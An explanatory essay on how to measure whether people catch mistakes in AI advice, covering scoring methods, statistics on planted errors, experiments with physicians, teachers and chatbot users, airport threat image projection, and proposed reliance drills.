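Say the minister rules on 100 building permits, and the AI gives the wrong answer on 20. She was right about 15 of those 20 before seeing the AI's advice, and she kept her answer on 12 of the 15 afterward. Her held-firm score is 12 out of 15, or 80%. The score leaves out the other five permits because she and the AI were both wrong on them.

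| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Held firm |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave way to bad advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Refused good advice |
| Same as the advice | Right or wrong | Right or wrong | Not scored |

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, explain why the last row is empty of information. If a person's first answer already matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether her final answer comes from relying on the AI or from her own judgment. The researchers used the score in a study in which 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis.

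Recording a first answer largely rules out ignorance as the reason someone missed the AI's mistake. The medical student who didn't know the heart sign would usually get the first answer wrong, so her case wouldn't count. EduPanel's experts would also get credit for keeping a correct score of their own, which they wouldn't get if only revisions were counted.

Luck affects the score. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and she has no good reason to stick to a guess when the adviser disagrees. If her guess was right and she switches to the adviser's wrong answer, the score still counts her as giving way to bad advice.

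Stubbornness inflates this score, just as indiscriminate suspicion inflates the catch rate. A minister who ignores the AI altogether never changes an answer and scores 100%. Schemmer and colleagues therefore pair the score with relative AI reliance, which is how often a person whose first answer was wrong switches to the AI's right answer. The stubborn minister scores zero on that measure. Neither score is very informative without the other, and the same is true of the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

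The held-firm score also discards the case where the minister and the AI start with the same wrong answer, but the AI's explanation makes her see the flaw and correct it. This may be the most impressive catch of all, and Raees and Papangelis (2026) show in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that older measures credit her for it.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI. Twenty collected a first answer in at least one experiment, and nine reported the held-firm score. Collecting a first answer is popular partly because researchers can't tell who changed their mind if everyone sees the advice immediately. But most studies gave members of the public low-stakes tasks, where asking for two answers is little trouble.

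If a minister must decide every case before she opens the draft, the adviser saves her very little work. A tester could ask her for a first answer on only a random sample of cases, but then she would know which cases were in the sample and could take more care over them. Like the EduPanel experts, she would also have her own answer to compare with the advice, so the held-firm score measures how well she defends a judgment she has already made. To learn whether she forms a judgment without being asked, a tester needs her catch rate on drafts she reads in her usual way.

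### When a second AI finds the errors

A minister who wants a good score can paste each draft into a second AI, ask it for mistakes and forward whatever it finds. Her catch rate is then the second AI's catch rate. Scoring false alarms as well doesn't solve this, because a good checker raises few of them. She would get a high d′, which combines catches and false alarms, but it would measure the checker's skill.

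Peh and colleagues analyze this problem in tests for job candidates who may use an AI assistant. They define a cheap strategy as one that takes little effort and none of the skill in question, such as pasting the task into the assistant and sending back the reply. The success rate of the best cheap strategy is the task's AI floor. Suppose that a person who can do the human part of the task passes, and that everyone else falls back on the AI. The chance of passing is then

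P = c + (1 − c)F

where F is the chance that the person can do the human part and c is now the AI floor, which has nothing to do with the criterion. Test designers have long used the same formula for multiple-choice questions, where c reflects lucky guesses.

If the second AI finds 90% of the planted errors, a minister who could find 20% of them herself will pass 92% of the time, and one who could find 80% will pass 98% of the time, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to six. If c is the share of errors the AI finds, the tester needs (1 + c) ÷ (1 − c) times as many tasks to measure people as precisely as before, at least for people who would find half the errors themselves. The test must be one and a half times as long if the AI finds 20% of the errors, three times as long if it finds 50%, and 19 times as long if it finds 90%, which would take a test from 20 planted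 errors to 380.

Floors this high are realistic. When Peh and colleagues gave a current commercial model a draft containing errors, along with the source, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. It also noticed two conflicting figures in all ten runs. The contract for the bankrupt firm is an error of this kind, because the accounts are attached. If the minister can use an AI, her catching the error is almost no evidence about her own reading.

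The proposed remedy is to estimate the floor before anyone takes the test. The tester runs the AI on each task many times without human help, counts how often it passes, and revises or drops the tasks it passes too often. This is an advantage over multiple-choice questions, where designers learn how often guessing works only after people have taken the test.

A tester has to try more than the laziest strategy. Of the 16 tasks in Peh and colleagues' question bank, ten held up against simple copying when judged on the work alone, but only three of those ten held up against every low-effort strategy the researchers tried, including pasting the task in pieces. Small edits to a task can also change how often the model makes a mistake. One task relied on a mistake that the model made in nine runs out of ten. After the researchers added six facts that made no difference to the human part, the model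 made the mistake in only four runs out of ten when it received the whole task at once. A tester therefore has to estimate the floor again after editing a task or changing the model.

They also lock the finished work, switch off the AI and ask candidates short questions about what they submitted. A tester who asks the minister to explain a rejection should likewise ask away from any screen.

The researchers work for an institute that is developing a commercial test, and they tried their tasks on simulated candidates with a single model. The formula doesn't depend on those trials, but it holds only if people turn to the AI just when they can't do the work themselves. A minister who could find every error might still paste all of her drafts into the second AI to save time. Her chance of passing would then be exactly c, so her score wouldn't measure her ability.

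### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose the minister has no second AI and catches all 20 errors that a tester has planted. A minister who misses 14% of such errors would still have about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row, since 0.86 multiplied by itself 20 times is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, the perfect score therefore rules out only miss rates above about 14%. In general, for n planted errors and no misses, the highest miss rate that the tester can't rule out is

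1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3 ÷ n once n is large. Peh and colleagues use this calculation to decide how many times to run an AI on a task, and it works equally well for a person who catches everything.

| Planted errors, all caught | Highest miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With one miss in 20, the upper bound on the true miss rate rises to 22%. A minister who catches 16 of 20 errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. If her colleague catches 12 of 20, the gap is 20 percentage points, plus or minus about 28, so the tester can't reliably rank them. The margins on d′ are also wide. Someone who catches 16 of 20 planted errors and wrongly rejects one of 20 good drafts has a d′ of 2.5, plus or minus about 1.1.

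Perfect scores are also a problem, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues also recommend, adds half to the number of catches and one to the number of errors, and likewise adds half to the number of false alarms and one to the number of good drafts. A minister who makes no mistakes on 20 bad and 20 good drafts then gets a d′ of about 4.0, while one who makes no mistakes on five of each gets about 2.8, only because the test was shorter.

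A government could estimate ministers' average catch rate fairly precisely by pooling many ministers' results, even if it could learn little about any one of them. But pooling adds less precision than the number of ratings suggests when people judge the same errors. EduPanel's 312 ratings of planted scores came from 12 people judging the same 26 errors, so one unusually obvious error would raise the catch rate for all 12.

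To judge one minister, the tester has to plant more errors, which changes her work. Replacing 59 good drafts with bad ones would raise the number of bad drafts in her year from 20 to 79 and lower the ratio of good drafts to bad from 49 to one to about 12 to one. A minister who noticed would have good reason to become more suspicious than usual.

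## Experiments that plant errors in AI advice

In a laboratory, a tester can plant as many errors as the statistical analysis requires, because the decisions have no real consequences. Researchers have done this with physicians, teachers and members of the public. In each experiment, people accepted a good deal of wrong advice, but it is often unclear why.

### False diagnoses for trained physicians

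Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case they could look at a recommendation from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, consult conventional reference sources, or both. The researchers gave 22 physicians unaltered recommendations and gave the other 22 a set in which three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

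According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis and the next steps they proposed. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing which group had written them.

The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 11.6 points. Qazi and colleagues report a larger adjusted gap of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) as their main result. They used a statistical model to estimate what the difference would have been if the two groups had been alike in the factors the model covers. The adjusted gap can exceed the simple difference if, for example, the group with planted errors happened to include stronger diagnosticians.

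Both figures understate the effect of a single planted error, because three of the second group's six recommendations were unaltered. If the errors did no damage on those three cases, the whole 11.6-point difference came from the three cases with false advice. The difference on those cases would then be about 23 points, and the physicians would have scored roughly 62% on them.

The trial measures how much worse physicians do with false advice than with sound advice, but it cannot show how often they catch errors. No group worked without advice, so the physicians' unaided score is unknown. If they would have scored 62% on those three cases unaided, the false advice did no harm and the sound advice helped the other group a lot, whereas if they would have scored 85%, the whole difference is harm from the false advice. A high score on a flawed case doesn't prove that a physician caught the error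 either, because the physician may never have opened the recommendation.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) provides the missing baseline, though for different physicians and cases. Its 46 physicians answered 70.8% of the questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model's help. When physicians had first answered correctly and the model was wrong, they resisted the wrong answer 64.6% of the time. This is the held-firm score described earlier, with a wide margin of error (51% to 78%). The mistakes were the model's own, so the study provides little evidence about planted ones, but it shows how much recording a first answer helps in interpreting the results.

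Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that any inaccurate information would have this effect. A false diagnosis from a senior colleague or a misprinted textbook might have misled the physicians as much, but the trial had no group that received errors from a human or printed source. It therefore can't show that physicians gave the advice extra weight because it came from a machine, as the term "automation bias" suggests.

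The reply matters less if the question is whether the physicians caught the errors. A misdiagnosed patient is no better off if the same mistake would have been equally persuasive in a textbook. Inaccurate information also varies in its effect, depending on whether people check it and whether they can. The reply does show that a better experiment would need to present the same error from two different sources.

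### The same wrong grade from a colleague and from an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran that comparison with grades. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so any teacher could work out the fair grade. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, worth 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, worth 2. The suggested grade was three points too harsh in the first case and too lenient in the second.

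The researchers also randomly labelled the suggested grade as coming from either a colleague or an AI. Teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

| Suggested grade of 5 | Fair grade | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
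| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues put the increase in uncorrected error at 22%, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by 1.38. The simple averages differ by only 0.20, or about 14%. Either way, the label had some effect, so the physicians' critics can't assume that the source of an error makes no difference. But the effect is small compared with the error itself. A teacher who kept the 5 would have been three points off. On average, teachers removed a little over half of a harsh error when they thought it came from a colleague and a little under half when they thought it came from an AI.

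The label made no statistically significant difference for lenient grades, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. When Goulas and colleagues analyzed both kinds of error together, however, they found that the label mattered more for harsh grades than for lenient ones.

They also write that teachers corrected lenient mistakes equally well under both labels. But under either label, teachers on average corrected lenient mistakes less well than harsh ones. Perhaps many teachers dislike giving a 2. One asked in the survey's comments how to grade a child who, if held back, would be married off at 12. A teacher who thinks like that may notice the full size of the error and still leave a generous grade alone. On this measure, she looks the same as a teacher who didn't look at the checklist.

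The explanation for the effect with harsh grades is less certain than the effect itself. Goulas and colleagues attribute 73% of the effect to teachers' higher opinion of the AI's ability, but they also report that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's, even for harsh grades. Teachers rated the source's ability, fairness and other qualities after grading, so they may have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had just done. Younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers appeared to defer most, but some of the differences between subgroups could be due to chance.

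Each teacher graded one exercise in a survey that typically took seven minutes. Ignorance can't explain many of the missed errors, because the checklist gave teachers the answer. A minister who receives a hospital plan has no list of its false claims.

### A chatbot that is secretly wrong half the time

In three experiments, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave a total of 1,372 participants seven short reasoning problems each and let them decide whether to ask for advice. The problems were of a kind where a wrong answer comes to mind easily. In a classic example, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents for the ball, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10, so the correct answer is five cents.

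Participants with access to the chatbot could ask it anything. If they asked about the problem they were solving, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short and confident explanation. The experiment randomized which answer it gave for each question, so about half of the advice was wrong.

In the first experiment, 238 people could consult the chatbot and 121 could not. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones.

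Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot caused mistakes, though, because its wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the problems wrong. Someone who thought about the bat-and-ball problem, settled on ten cents and then saw that the chatbot agreed would count as following its wrong advice, even though they had reached the answer themselves.

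Setting the chatbot to be wrong lowered the share of correct answers by 14.3 percentage points, but people consulted it on only 52.8% of those questions. Assuming it had no effect on the questions where they didn't consult it, its wrong advice led to about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations (14.3 ÷ 0.528). So in roughly 27 of the 80 cases per 100 where people followed wrong advice, they would have answered correctly on their own. In most of the others, they would probably have made the same mistake without the chatbot.

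Averaged over right and wrong advice, people who had the chatbot solved about 51% of the problems, five percentage points more than people working alone. They were also more confident (77 out of 100, compared with 65), and their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers.

#### Time pressure, trust and intelligence

In the second experiment, 485 people had access to the chatbot on all but one question, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per question. The time limit lowered performance on the question without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. It had a negligible effect on how often people followed wrong advice, which was 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without.

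People under time pressure also followed correct advice less often, 67.4% of the time instead of 80.3%. They thus departed from right answers slightly more often than from wrong ones, although some may simply have run out of time. Pooling all three experiments, Shaw and Nave found that time pressure cut the share of wrong advice that people replaced with a correct answer by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%, and raised the share they replaced with another wrong answer to 13.8%. A minister working to a deadline may similarly reject a bad draft but issue an order that is also wrong.

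People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, someone one standard deviation above the average in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Someone one standard deviation above the average on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, had about a quarter of the odds. In the second experiment, trust again predicted following the chatbot and intelligence did not, but that analysis combined right and wrong advice. Both patterns reappeared in the pooled data. Participants answered the trust questions after the problems, so a high trust score may partly reflect having believed the chatbot during the experiment.

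#### Payment with feedback

The third experiment tested whether bonuses and feedback would make people more careful. Of 450 participants recruited online, 238 earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they were right. The other 212 received neither bonuses nor feedback. Participants with bonuses and feedback rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% for the others. The false alarms, in which people rejected correct advice, show that this difference was not just greater suspicion.

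| After consulting the chatbot | Rejected its wrong answers | Rejected its right answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Sensitivity (d′), calculated here from the published percentages, roughly quadrupled, while the criterion (c) shifted only slightly toward objecting more readily. The rewarded participants caught more wrong answers and raised fewer false alarms. It probably helped that Shaw and Nave paid for correct answers and not for rejections. The percentages cover only questions where people chose to consult the chatbot, and the rewarded group may have chosen differently, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

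Even with the bonus and the feedback, when people asked the chatbot for an answer and got a wrong one, they followed it more than half the time. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the bonus and the feedback. The bonus may have made people work harder, or the feedback may have taught them that the chatbot was often wrong.

### Telling physicians when to doubt

A less demanding remedy is to tell people when to double-check the advice. Lahore University of Management Sciences registered a trial of this idea, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with a start date in January 2026 and a planned enrollment of 50 physicians. Both groups receive diagnostic recommendations from a language model, ChatGPT-5.1 in the registry's example. One group also receives a cue that anchors the physicians on the model's baseline accuracy and uses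 a color to signal confidence in the recommendation for each case.

The two parts should affect the scores differently. A general accuracy figure applies equally to good and bad recommendations, so it can make a physician more or less suspicious, or persuade her to check more, but it can't help her identify which recommendations are wrong. The colors can help her do that. Suppose the low-confidence color appears on 80% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones. A physician who rejects every recommendation in that color, without reading them, will have a d′ of about 2.1. Patients might well benefit, but the score would reflect how well the colors were assigned rather than the physician's own judgment.

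A tester can assess the physician by planting some errors under the high-confidence color. If the physician catches fewer of these errors than physicians who see no colors, the cue has shifted her attention from high-confidence cases to others without increasing it overall. She may still be better off with the cue if high-confidence cases seldom contain errors.

### Unwilling to check, or unable

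Participants caught 20% of wrong answers without a bonus or feedback and 42% with both, so they evidently could have caught more all along. The same treatment raised performance on the question without the chatbot from 42.4% to 64.2%, so many people who had seemed unable to solve such problems had not been trying very hard. This complicates using an unaided first answer to rule out ignorance, because a person who makes little effort on it will look more ignorant than she is.

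In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave said that whether people stop to think often has little to do with capacity, because the thinking required is easy. Shaw added that participants needed little verification to see whether the chatbot was right. Checking an answer to the bat-and-ball problem, for example, takes one addition.

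Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle. They chose questions on which their AI was almost always wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, but received no feedback on how they were doing.

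| | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No money at stake | 27–28% | 7–11% |
| Money at stake | 27–33% | 14–17% |

Across the three experiments, payment raised the share of correct answers among people with AI advice by five to seven points. This was partly because they asked for advice less often. In the last experiment, though, the advice appeared automatically, and the share of correct answers still doubled, from 7% to 14%, so people must have overridden the advice more often. Payment can therefore improve resistance to bad advice even when people get no feedback showing that the adviser is wrong, which makes it more likely that payment also contributed to the results of Shaw and Nave's experiment.

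Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment but not their capacity to do so. The data only partly support this, because paid participants with AI advice still did much worse than participants without it. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that larger payments might close the rest of the gap, but that is uncertain. Participants also couldn't verify details such as the color of a turtle from the screen, so they could check the advice only against their memories.

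When no money was at stake, people without AI declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, while people with AI declined at most 6%. One experiment also measured confidence, which was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. A minister can similarly return a draft and ask for more evidence without declaring it wrong. A test that records only whether she signs or rejects a draft will miss this response, even though it may be the first to disappear when an adviser always has an answer.

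Other experiments show that effort isn't enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people as they completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective without any visible failure. The researchers tracked where participants looked, what they did and what they reported. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Their checks were too generic to expose the defect, or produced evidence of it that they misread. Paying them to check harder might only have led them to run more of the same checks.

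Expertise also matters. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
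|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced. Differences in effort could produce this pattern, but differences in skill are a more natural explanation.

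So a low catch rate can mean that a person won't check or that she can't, and often it means some of each. How much this damages the test depends on what the tester wants to know. To find out whether the minister is still judging the drafts she signs, the test should detect unwillingness to check, and it would be a mistake to pay her before measuring it. But if the tester wants to know whether she *could* judge them, for instance because the government is deciding how much authority to leave with her, a catch rate from an ordinary week will underestimate her ability.

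By running the test twice, a tester can measure both how many errors a minister ordinarily catches and how many she can catch. First, the tester plants errors among the minister's drafts during ordinary work. Later, the tester announces a second round, allows enough time and rewards correct decisions. Suppose the minister catches 20% of the errors in the first round and 42% in the second, with no more false alarms. The extra 22 points represent errors that she can catch but ordinarily doesn't. She may have missed the remaining 58% because the reward was too small or because the errors were too hard for her.

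A minister who catches 90% of the planted errors in the second round has the skill, and may need fewer drafts or a reason to care about them. If she catches 25% after her best effort, urging her to be careful will achieve little, and she needs training, better evidence or an independent expert.

The teachers in Goulas and colleagues' study don't fit this division neatly. They were able to catch the error, because the checklist left them little to work out, and checking took seconds. Some of those who thought the grade came from an AI may have shown the strong form of automation bias, in which a person sees the error and accepts the advice anyway. Money might not change that person's mind.

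### Advisers that are seldom wrong

Most of these experiments used advisers that nobody would keep.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues (film details) | nearly all |
| Shaw and Nave (reasoning problems) | about half |
| Qazi and colleagues (group with planted errors) | half |
| Dratsch and colleagues (mammograms) | 30%, after ten correct suggestions |
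| Dong and colleagues (teaching videos) | about a quarter |

Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment followed about 80% of wrong answers, and this finding could carry over reasonably well to the minister, although her adviser is wrong in only 2% of its drafts. The participants had far more reason for suspicion than she does, but that would have helped them only if they noticed that the advice was bad. They seem not to have realized how poor the chatbot was. They had no feedback, and those who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident at the end. For people in that position, a lower error rate might change little.

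The participants behind the 42% figure learned after each question whether they had been right, so those who trusted the chatbot soon found out that it was unreliable. The same feedback about an adviser that is right 98% of the time would mostly teach people to trust it. Money might still make them check its answers, but the feedback would discourage checking. The mammogram experiment hints that this effect could be strong, since the radiologists began with ten correct suggestions and then did very badly on the wrong ones. However, it had no comparison group that began with bad suggestions, so the early correct ones may not be the cause.

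The rarity of errors also affects whether it is sensible to copy an AI's answers. With a chatbot that is wrong half the time, someone who copies every answer gets 50% right, and Shaw and Nave's unpaid participants could do nearly as well alone. Those who received the bonus and feedback did slightly better without the chatbot (64.2%) than with it (63.3%), so it was no help to them on average. Nave told The Capitol Forum that it makes sense to surrender to an AI when it is right. Copying the laboratory chatbot was a poor strategy, but it may be reasonable for a minister to copy an adviser that is right 98% of the time, at least on drafts where a mistake would do little harm.

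People also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, and this prevalence effect would lower the minister's catch rate further. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people are as reluctant to say "I don't know" when the AI is usually right.

The comparisons within an experiment are safer to apply to other settings than the percentages. It is reasonable to expect that a minister with a stake in the outcome will catch more errors than one without, and that expertise will help her catch errors that effort alone can't expose. But the fact that people in Philadelphia accepted 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers to riddles doesn't mean she will miss 80% of her adviser's mistakes.

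An experiment could settle much of this by giving different groups the same errors at different rates, but testing low rates requires many participants or many questions per person. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the 238 people with the chatbot answered about 1,670 questions in total. They consulted it on roughly 440 questions where it was set to be wrong. At an error rate of 2%, there would have been about 18 such cases. To get 440, Shaw and Nave would have needed nearly 6,000 participants, or 175 answers from each of the 238.

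## Planting errors in live work

An experiment on rare errors needs many cases, and ordinary work supplies them. A doctor may answer 10,000 emails a year, and an airport screener looks at even more bags. A tester who plants a few errors in that work can also follow the same people for months. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly measured reliance on AI in one-off interactions and know less about how it changes over time.

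### Fictional weapons in real baggage

The best-studied program of this kind is threat image projection (TIP), airport software that inserts prerecorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags, usually in 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the software inserted one. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the fictional item. If it didn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. A screener who doesn't respond to an inserted image in time gets a message that she missed it (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

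The software also records each screener's catch rate. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores. It therefore matters whether the scores reflect the screeners' skill.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,199,838 threat images that software had inserted into scans of bags shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The software altered 2.9% of the scans. The screeners knew it was monitoring them, but not which scans it had altered.

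Some screeners get easier images than others by chance, so a short test may rank them wrongly. Buser and colleagues measured this problem with a statistic called reliability, which is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them and not from luck. They split each screener's insertions at random into two halves and checked how closely the two scores agreed across all the screeners. A longer test is more reliable, according to a standard formula that fitted the airport's data well:

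new reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

Here *r* is the reliability of the original test, and *k* is the new test's length divided by the original's. For example, doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to 0.82.

| Reliability | Recommended for | Insertions per screener, first half-year | Insertions per screener, last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
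| 0.7 | a first indication, or comparing groups | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | decisions about individuals, at a minimum | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | decisions about individuals, ideally | 357 | 728 |

The average screener faced 345 insertions in half a year. That was enough to rank screeners roughly, but often not enough to decide whether a particular screener needs retraining. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners faced fewer than the 324 insertions needed for a reliability of 0.8, and nobody faced 728.

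The required numbers doubled because the scores had bunched together near the maximum. The average catch rate rose over the four years to about 90%. When almost everyone catches almost everything, scores differ little, and luck accounts for more of the difference. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images. Each of the airport's two libraries held about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of them every year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, but recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

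These figures don't apply directly to a minister. Reliability measures how well a test ranks people, so it would be zero if all ministers were equally good, however long the test was. A tester who wants to know one minister's catch rate needs a confidence interval instead.

#### Do the scores predict anything real?

The airport also sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items in their bags. In 1,184 of these covert tests, the screeners caught 79% of the items. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation above the average had about 1.5 times the odds of catching a real item. If an average screener catches 79%, that screener would catch roughly 85%, and one whose score was one standard deviation below the average would catch roughly 72%.

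This is good evidence that TIP measures something useful, though "predict" is slightly too strong, because Buser and colleagues used TIP scores from the six months before and the six months after each covert test. Success also depended heavily on how well the auditors had hidden the item. A screener's odds of success in the most complex tests were about one eighth of those in the simplest.

The scores are less useful as absolute figures. Screeners caught planted images more often than real items, and Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that someone with a TIP score of 90% will catch 90% of real threats. The 79% is not the catch rate for real attackers either, because the airport's own staff chose the items and where to put them.

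One possible reason for the gap is that the planted images look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of TIP images, and 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. The share was 8% for images of bags and 65% for images of loose items in a tray. A bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, for example, or lie at an odd angle among neatly packed belongings.

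*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested how much this matters by having 83 professional screeners search 600 such images, mixed with many harmless ones. Items at an odd angle were easier to spot, but items that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, the miss rate at the airport that supplied the images would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. If the same holds at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, odd angles explain only a small part of the gap between planted and real items. The rest may be because the auditors hid items better than the software did.

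The TIP scores also lack a false-alarm rate. The system recorded only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected, and many of those rejections were correct, for instance because a passenger had packed too large a bottle. Screeners can therefore raise their scores by pressing the button at the slightest doubt. Some airports use a version of TIP that shows complete prerecorded bags, so they can include bags known to be harmless and count the false alarms.

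### Reliance drills

The reliance drills that Hunter and colleagues propose would do much the same for AI advice. One of their examples is a doctor whose AI assistant drafts replies to patients' emails. The drill has five steps:

1. Choose the error. It must not be too obvious, but it must make the draft worse than what the doctor would have written alone. If accuracy is all that matters, a small mistake is enough. If speed matters too, a quick and roughly correct answer may still be better than a slow and perfect one, so the planted error has to be larger. When nobody can say how large, the investigators can plant errors of several sizes.
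2. Assess the risk. An unannounced drill during ordinary work gives the most realistic results, but a missed error might reach a patient. The hospital can set up the email system to block sending during a drill, and let doctors suspend drills when a patient needs an urgent reply. Some settings are too dangerous for any live drill. Hunter and colleagues give the example of nuclear command, where they would allow drills only in a separate training environment.
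3. Run the drill. Occasionally, perhaps in one email per thousand, a hidden instruction makes the AI include some false medical information. A doctor who tries to send the email has failed.
4. Check for harm. The investigators correct any damage and explain the exercise to the doctors. They also watch for less obvious effects, such as anxiety, excessive distrust of the AI, or doctors who switch to another AI that nobody monitors.
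5. Correct the over-reliance. A doctor who fails gets a warning, and one who keeps failing takes a course. If many doctors fail, the hospital can add safeguards or, in an extreme case, stop using the AI.

Planting an error in one email per thousand would barely disturb the doctor's work, but it would produce little data. A doctor who answers 50 emails a day would see one planted error every 20 working days. Reaching 100, about the number that gave airports a reliability of 0.7, would take 2,000 working days, or almost nine years, and the hospital would presumably have replaced the AI several times by then. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, the doctor would reach 100 planted errors in 69 working days, but would see about three every two days.

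Pooling helps a hospital more than it helps a government. Together, a hundred doctors would meet 100 planted errors in four weeks, even at one per thousand, and the hospital would learn roughly how often its doctors catch such errors on average. At that rate, a minister who receives 1,000 drafts a year would meet only one planted error in that time. Even at the airport's rate, she would need nearly three and a half years to reach 100, and many ministers don't stay in office that long.

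Hunter and colleagues proposed the reliance drill in 2024 and outlined a trial of it, but nobody appears to have published one since. In their design, at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work alone, and a second would have AI advice. A third would have the same advice, but with deliberate errors on one or two questions that didn't count toward the score, and would then learn how they had done on those questions. The drill would have worked if the third group relied on bad advice less than the second for the rest of the test. If the third group's overall score was lower, the students might have become too suspicious.

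The design is well suited to testing whether a drill changes behavior. Hunter and colleagues suggest adding a fourth group that gets the altered advice but no feedback, which would also show whether the feedback causes the change. But one or two planted errors show almost nothing about a particular student, and an effect that lasts an hour may be gone after a month of ordinary work.

### Estimating the errors nobody caught

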